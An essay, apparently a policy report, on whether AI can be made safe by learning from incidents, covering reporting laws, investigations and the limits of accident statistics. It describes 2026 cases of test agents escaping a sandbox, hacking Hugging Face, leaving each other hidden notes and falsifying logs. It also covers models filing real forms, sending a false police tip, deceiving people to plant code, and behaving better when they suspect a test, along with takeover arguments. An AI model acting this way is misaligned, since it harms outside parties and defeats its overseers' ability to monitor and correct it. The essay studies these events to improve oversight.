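Introducing a technology in stages works only if early failures are small. A volunteer's reaction to a drug harms only that volunteer, but a single laboratory accident with a microbe that spreads could start an epidemic. Starting with a few experiments would make such an accident less likely but no less severe, and some failures might be so severe that no one could learn from them.

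Expanding use in stages limits harm only if the harm appears before the next expansion. Suppose a product injures people two years after they first use it, and the number of users doubles every six months. By the time the first users are injured, sixteen times as many people will be using it. A company that waited six months between stages would have seen no injuries before then.

Finally, early failures have to resemble later ones. In January 2016, in Rennes, France, six men began taking repeated doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. More than eighty people had already taken it, in single doses or smaller daily doses, without serious harm. On the fifth day one of the six fell ill, and he later died. The morning after he went into hospital, staff gave the other five another dose, and four of them developed neurological symptoms. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline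 the following year and now expects trials on healthy volunteers to stop dosing after a single serious reaction that the drug might have caused.

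## The record of AI failures so far

A drug trial can stop after one serious reaction only if somebody notices it. In 2026 AI companies learned, sometimes months afterwards, that models they were testing had acted on real organisations outside the tests. AI is now widely used and often fails, which are the first two steps of the learning cycle. Companies and officials have also begun to detect and investigate failures, but mostly voluntarily, and no American official can yet require the whole industry to adopt a remedy.

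### What public databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. Its founder modeled it on aviation's accident records and argued that companies repeat mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of them. Anyone can submit an event, and editors file all the news stories about it under one incident. Entries range from faked videos of politicians to crashes of self-driving cars. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

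CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that only a few independent databases document AI incidents and that they rely mainly on the press. The databases are useful as a list of ways AI can fail, but they can't provide an accident rate, because nobody knows how often people use AI or are subject to it. The number of ChatGPT users is a poor substitute, because it doesn't measure exposure to face recognition or faked videos. OpenAI put that number at about 300 million a week in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, so incidents per user fell by about 40 per cent while the number of incidents rose by 55 per cent. That fall is weak evidence that AI became safer.

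The number of recorded incidents also depends on what journalists cover. If they wrote about one failure in 100 last year and one in 50 this year, the count would double even if the number of failures hadn't changed. A faked video of a candidate makes the news, while a chatbot's bad medical advice to one person usually doesn't. Self-driving cars are an exception, because NHTSA requires crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage.

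As of July 2025, researchers had no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's own definition includes near misses, but the press seldom hears of those, and some of the most informative failures of 2026 first appeared in companies' private logs.

### Three events of 2026

All three events involved AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, to pursue a goal someone gave them.

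OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how good its models were at hacking and had switched off their usual safeguards. The models escaped the isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

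OpenAI then let two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other hidden notes, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

The second event involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had told one to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

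In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

| Event | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | OpenAI recognised its own agents days after Hugging Face had stopped them |
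| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | Public in October, about five months after the first applications |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic | About two months to detect, then a week or so to tell the police |

Hugging Face had the skills to recognise an attack, and it caught the one event that looked like one. An incomplete form or a mistaken tip looks like something a person might send, so the recipients had little reason to suspect an AI model. Detecting failures like these depends on the company reading its own logs.

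Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but the list of known cases is certainly incomplete. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly admitted such failures, and by October Meta and Google had too.

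The number of attempts is also missing. Twenty stray visa applications would be alarming if the model had tried the task 200 times, but much less so if it had tried two million times. Anthropic could probably calculate the number of attempts from its records. If companies published such figures in the same format, outsiders could track a precursor rate, as the NTSB did with close encounters between aircraft near Washington.

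### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

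The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee them. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker plants instructions that make an agent misbehave, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident, because the agent was instructed to take them.

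In an earlier test at Anthropic, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went on to reach the wider internet. Only that further step could count as a control incident, because the researcher had asked the model to break out.

The definition also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face breach was both. The visa applications and the police tip involved no break-in, but they fit the agencies' example of unauthorised communication with outsiders.

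A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might try to open a forbidden website and find it blocked.

These definitions give companies a common vocabulary, but their counts are not yet comparable, because each company must decide which actions are "significant" and the agencies leave a shared severity score for future work. The NSA's announcement also describes control incidents more narrowly than the document does, as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026), whereas the document includes events that never affect an outside party. A company that followed the announcement could leave out a case in which an agent tampered with its monitoring but harmed nobody.

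### Three sets of reporting rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Its reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | US guidance of October 2026 |
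|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Any organisation that trains or tests highly capable agents and chooses to take part |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents", nearly all involving death, injury or catastrophe | Serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Control incidents |
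| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| How soon | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No legal deadline |
| Near misses | Not required | Not required | Included |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Companies should work with outside auditors |

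Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the California deadlines. Each violation of the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a text published by the law firm Sidley shows that members of the public can report incidents too. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore, in principle, file a report itself.

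The California deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does nothing to speed up detection. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within a week or two of finding the false tip. If SB 53 had applied and Anthropic had told the state at the same time, it would probably have met the deadline, even though the model had sent the tip more than two months earlier.

The White House has made a stronger demand than the October guidance. Earlier that month, a new federal task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

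### Why California's law did not cover the breach

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later said that lawmakers had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm. In the first, somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury. In the second, a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in injured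 nobody and caused no known damage on that scale.

The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is harder to say whether this kind applied, because the agents had falsified some of their logs. The law makes an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception, and KQED reads that exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception does not clearly apply. The state would still have had to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. METR and Redwood also did not publish their findings until late August, after Snow had testified.

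His reading was therefore defensible, but it meant that if a developer lost control of hundreds of agents and they broke into another company, the developer would not have to report it to the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

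On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that, eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach well but probably excludes the visa applications and the false tip, which didn't involve breaking through security. OpenAI made the proposal when the legislative session was nearly over, and in mid-September the think tank GovAI was still describing the same gap in the law.

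### Evaluators inside the companies

No law required OpenAI to let anyone investigate the breach, and OpenAI set the terms. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An airline or manufacturer that joins an NTSB investigation cannot set such limits. The findings about the agents are still valuable, but they do little to explain why OpenAI carried on after the first signs of trouble.

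Since then both companies have given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

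Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The staff may see as much as a bank examiner does, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation and don't work for an authority that can give the company orders. Because METR works inside both companies, it could notice the same failure in each, although confidentiality may limit how much it can tell one about the other.

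Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups instead of established cybersecurity firms. Such firms know more about tracing break-ins and securing networks. A control incident is different because an AI model took an action that nobody requested, and cybersecurity firms have less experience in working out why. An investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach needs both kinds of expertise.

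### A public review board

In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a more official investigator, a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposals would also create safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use and have CISA coordinate more closely with technology companies.

The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. It published detailed reports, including one that blamed Microsoft's security failures for a Chinese break-in to officials' email. But it could not compel companies to give evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would be more useful if it could demand logs and interview staff, and if a change of administration could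 not easily end its work. Congress would also have to act quickly, because pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### GovAI's proposals and the risk of lawsuits

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU.

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover models during training, testing and internal use. SB 53's narrow definition left out the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test.
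3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, so that the company involved does not choose the investigators or their questions.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Hugging Face could see that an automated attacker was in its systems, but OpenAI took days to recognise the agents as its own.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. This matters more when agents can falsify their logs.
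6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require companies to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The sixth recommendation addresses the main practical objection to the others. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe exactly what failed, which safeguards fell short, and what engineers knew at the time. Other developers need that information to avoid the same failure, but plaintiffs and prosecutors want it too.

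OpenAI's experience shows that the worry is realistic. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company for information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices and accused the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. The state also says OpenAI's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued over an event that its own law had not required OpenAI to report, so another company might conclude that it should disclose as little as possible.

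Companies also take a risk when they don't disclose a failure. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so somebody might have traced it to OpenAI even if OpenAI had said nothing. Cruise lost its permits and paid a fine after it failed to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

One possible compromise is to protect only some reports, as aviation does. NASA's reporting system protects pilots who report accidental violations, but not those involved in accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reports a near miss or a harmless control incident, but still allow lawsuits if its agents break into another business. Congress could also keep an investigator's conclusions out of damages cases, as it does with the NTSB's reports, and let the courts gather their own evidence. Broader immunity would bring in more reports, but it would weaken one of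 the few pressures on companies to prevent serious failures.

### From findings to remedies

Companies have made some changes on their own. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This form of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In late August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was rewriting its safety rules.

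Other remedies are fairly simple. The October guidance recommends that companies give agents access only to an approved list of websites where possible. An agent restricted this way should not have reached the live visa form or the police tip page unless somebody had approved those pages. The guidance also advises companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses, test their controls before relying on them, and strengthen containment before restarting after an incident. Restricting access to websites makes some work harder, because a company that wants an agent to use the open internet eventually has to test it there.

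AI companies still share lessons with each other mostly voluntarily. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, security threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how members use the agreement. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing as an area for future work.

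Enforcement is the weakest step in the United States. SB 53 lets California punish a developer for failing to publish a safety plan or report a critical incident, but it gives no official the power to order every developer to fix a particular fault, as the FAA can with an airworthiness directive. The attorney general's lawsuit could force changes at OpenAI, but not at its competitors. The European Commission has more power under the AI Act. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine a provider that does not comply. Its power is less clear over models not yet on sale, such as one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not yet released.

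## Where AI differs from earlier technologies

An airworthiness directive issued after one crash can protect passengers for years, because hundreds of aircraft of the same design will keep flying for decades. AI companies replace their designs within months, so a fix to one design may not stay useful for as long. Several differences like this weaken the comparison with railways, cars and airliners, but a few others make AI easier to learn from.

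### Short model lifetimes

Anthropic introduced four models in about seven months of 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April. Mythos 5 was in use by July. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is dated 1 September. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, so 5.1 was the newest model for only 69 days. Companies often keep an older model available for a while, but many users move to the new one.

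The changes between models can also be large. On 23 September, when Fable 5.1 was three weeks old, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than it on tasks with checkable results. Aircraft makers rely on stable designs to carry lessons from one model to the next, and AI companies' designs are much less stable.

Suppose a model is used a billion times and never deletes a customer's files without permission. By the rule of three, the rate of such deletions is probably below three per billion uses, for that model and that mix of uses. But if the model had access to files in only one use in 1,000, then only a million uses could have ended in a deletion, and the upper limit for those is three per million.

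The company then releases a successor, and customers give it access to files in one use out of ten, so a billion uses would include 100 million with access. Even if the successor were exactly as safe as the old model, the old record would be consistent with about 300 deletions. If the successor behaves differently, the old record puts no limit on the number of deletions.

Each AI model is in use for only a short time, but the amount of use partly makes up for this. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each used it only once a week, they would pass a billion uses in nine days, so frequent failures show up quickly. Failures that take longer to appear may not be found until after the model has been replaced. If a model writes software with a security hole that attackers find nine months later, its developer may have replaced the model three times by then.

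Developers use the records of earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to doubt that its current models have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developer's intentions. The report lists as a limitation of its case that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. A newer model also isn't necessarily safer in every respect. In Anthropic's routine safety tests, Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

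An assessment of an AI system can go out of date even without a new release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and its surrounding software, and users change what they do with it. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw that finding when an assumption no longer holds.

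### Models that recognise tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in one test before its release. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without behaving any differently. But when such a model behaves well, the tester cannot easily tell whether it did so because it suspected a test or would have done so anyway. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If every run counts as evidence, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below about 0.3 per cent. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those runs, and only the other 40 are counted, the upper limit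 rises to about 7 per cent. Excluding all 960 runs is the most pessimistic reading, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

Small experiments suggest that a model can behave very differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. There is some further support, because Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the purpose-built traps but then cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. Four days before Fable 5.2 came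 out, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

Work at OpenAI suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests than in the real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

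These results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model and on what the model takes the test to be about, which makes it harder to correct for than a bias that always ran the same way. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company does not report whether those choices became better or worse.

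When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because the model can mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

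One close parallel from earlier technology is Volkswagen, which sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. American researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas no one is known to have programmed Claude to look for tests. But the remedy, measuring behaviour in real use, may be similar. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use directly, though this helps only with failures that can safely be left to appear in real use.

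### What counts as a use

Road deaths have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. With AI, the unit could be a message, a conversation, a finished task or an hour of an agent's work. The choice of unit can change which of two systems looks safer, as it did with the airline and the city bus.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much the measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to outside systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended with four break-ins, or one per 120 million. The second rate is a poor measure of the danger, because most of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely.

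One model also behaves like several products, depending on what it is connected to and how it is run. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a modest model can become a powerful agent when somebody connects it to tools, gives it a memory and lets it run in a loop. A developer that tests only the model has not tested that agent.

People also keep finding new uses for AI, and testers cannot list them all beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests and how they perform in the world. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before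 on standard tests.

Reporting a separate rate for each kind of use would solve part of this problem. For example, a company could report how often its coding agents delete files per million tasks in which they had permission to delete them. But it could not report a rate for a use that nobody has identified yet.

### Faults that copies share

Copies of an AI model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas tired drivers make their mistakes separately. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all three fields.

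Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use software that has a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, there is an average of one failure a day, and staff soon learn what to watch for. If all the hospitals use the same AI model and the same event triggers the fault everywhere, they all fail together about once in 1,000 days, with no failures in between. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but after 500 days the independent systems would have failed about 500 times, while the shared model would have a 60 per cent chance of not having failed at all.

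Buying AI models from different companies may not fully protect against shared flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models process information in similar ways, and Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour like that of Mythos 5 in other companies' models. Shared flaws also matter for monitoring because, according to AISI, one advanced AI agent typically monitors another. If both miss the same problems, the second is a poor backup, just as the generators in Fukushima's basements were poor backups because one flood could disable them together.

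### Attackers

People who want to misuse an AI model search for its weaknesses, whereas a physical cause of failure such as metal fatigue involves no intent. Airlines face deliberate attacks too, but aviation statisticians usually treat them separately, as Boeing's accident summary does by leaving out hijacking and sabotage. Nobody could have estimated the danger of the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the rate of earlier hijackings, because the attackers had thought of a new way to use an aircraft.

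In December 2025 a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the institute's attempts to get past AI companies' safeguards. Testers could still bypass every system in some way. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase.

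That is real progress, and it would deter a casual user. But somebody who spends several hours finding a method can then share it, and thousands of others can use it in minutes. A year without misuse might mean that the safeguards were strong, or that nobody capable had tried to break them yet. The effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore a better measure of its strength than the number of times it has been broken, though that effort can fall suddenly when attackers get better tools.

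### What makes AI easier to learn from

AI developers also have advantages that Hutchinson and the Comet investigators lacked. An AI company can keep a full transcript of what its model wrote and did, including in runs where nothing seemed to go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how useful such records are and how easily a search can miss something. The company's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

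Few industries could search back seven months for a near miss that nobody had reported. But the company relied on a Claude model to evaluate other Claude models' behavior, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their logs.

Investigators can also re-run an event, as Hutchinson did after Armagh. AISI rebuilt its July test in simulation, ran Mythos 5 through it repeatedly and asked the model about its instructions. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An accident investigator could not put a pilot through the same flight dozens of times without the pilot remembering the earlier ones. However, a model may recognise the re-run as a simulation, and the reasons it writes down may not be what caused its actions.

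Testing an AI is cheap compared with crashing cars or flying prototypes, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. But running one scenario 10,000 times mainly gives a precise estimate of how the AI behaves in that scenario. Testing may also be expensive for outsiders, and cost was one reason peralice tried only one change to one task.

Finally, a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair or withdraw it for every user at once, while owners of recalled cars may leave them unrepaired for years. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage bad decisions, and began to withdraw it three days later. But the faulty update had reached hundreds of millions of people just as quickly, and OpenAI admitted that it had no pre-release test specifically for flattery.

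Nobody can make such a repair to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall these models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Providers also cannot monitor a copy on somebody's own computer.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

All these advantages help people learn after a failure. In "Existential Risks" (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and wrote that with these "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argued that some disasters would be that severe, and that people must foresee and prevent them because learning by trial and error requires somebody to survive and try again. By the same argument, a clean record offers little reassurance, since nobody would be left to record the first failure.

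The argument is sound, but it does not show that AI could cause such a disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued that it could in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He expects developers to build AI that could overpower humanity, and he thinks current methods would probably leave it with goals its makers did not intend. In his view, tests on weaker or confined systems would not reliably reveal this, because a capable system with such goals would have a reason to behave well until it could overpower humanity. The first real test would therefore come when failure was already fatal. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. Unlike AI developers in this scenario, NASA could apply what it learned from losing the Mars Polar Lander to its next mission.

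Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He accepts that people may get only one attempt with a system able to take over, but says Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nothing can be learned beforehand. Weaker systems may show the same faults in milder forms, and researchers can provoke those faults in experiments and test remedies. Yudkowsky answers that the remedies may stop working once the system is much more capable. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether lessons from one model apply to a stronger one, the same question Downer raised about aircraft.

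The failures of 2026 support part of each position. Models acted against real people and companies, and some recognised when they were being tested, as Yudkowsky would expect. These failures happened while the models were weak enough to stop, which gave researchers the kind of material Christiano hoped for. But Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to fail in survivable ways, so these events cannot show which position is right.

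Evidence that repairs last from one model to the next would be more informative. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether training had improved the newer models or the models had recognised that they were being tested. If training improved them, a lesson has carried over, but if they recognised the test, the fault may still be there and has become harder to detect.

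### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow a slower and more familiar course. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) separates the invention of an AI method from the products built on it and from the changes people make to use those products. The last step can go only as fast as organisations change. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's main effects will likewise take decades.

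Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a business will not hand important decisions to an AI system until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, so dangerous faults should appear early, when they do little harm. They also argue that people can control a system without outthinking it, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it, and designing equipment that fails safely. They therefore want governments to prepare to absorb failures and recover from them, much as Wildavsky recommended, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

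Critics reply that AI is already spreading unusually fast. Bengio and colleagues say that people have adopted it faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying a tool and depending on it. They cite survey figures from 2024 showing that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since then.

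A more serious objection is that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption gives hospitals and factories time to adapt, but it does not protect against this kind of harm.

The details of the 2026 failures lend more support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which someone had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet and told it that it had no connection. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Ordinary security measures would probably have prevented these cases without solving the problem of AI's goals.

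AISI's response also looks like the learning cycle working quickly. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

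Developers are less sure that there will always be time. In September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). In a system card that month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

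*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. Its view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the titles suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a system with the full range of human abilities in the near future. They still disagree about how soon that could happen, and whether limits on permissions and access would hold against such a system. In 2026, limits of this kind often failed because of simple mistakes. Such failures would become less common if people made fewer of these mistakes, but that would not be enough if safety requires that they never make one.

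### The evidence dilemma

Officials have to decide what to do before anyone settles this dispute. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Officials who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for firm evidence, AI may cause harm before they get it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become too entrenched to change. With AI, the evidence may also be about a system that has already been replaced. The report says that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that length kept tripling each year, a law that took two years to pass would apply to agents handling tasks nine times as long as those lawmakers had studied.

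Rules based on computing power show the drawback of regulating early. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Officials chose a measure they could check, at a time when more training was the main way to improve a model. Companies then found that using more computing power for each answer also improves results. Ansari suggests that an ability that once required 10²⁶ calculations of training might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way. Such a model would fall well below the EU's threshold, even though an earlier model with the same ability would be well above it.

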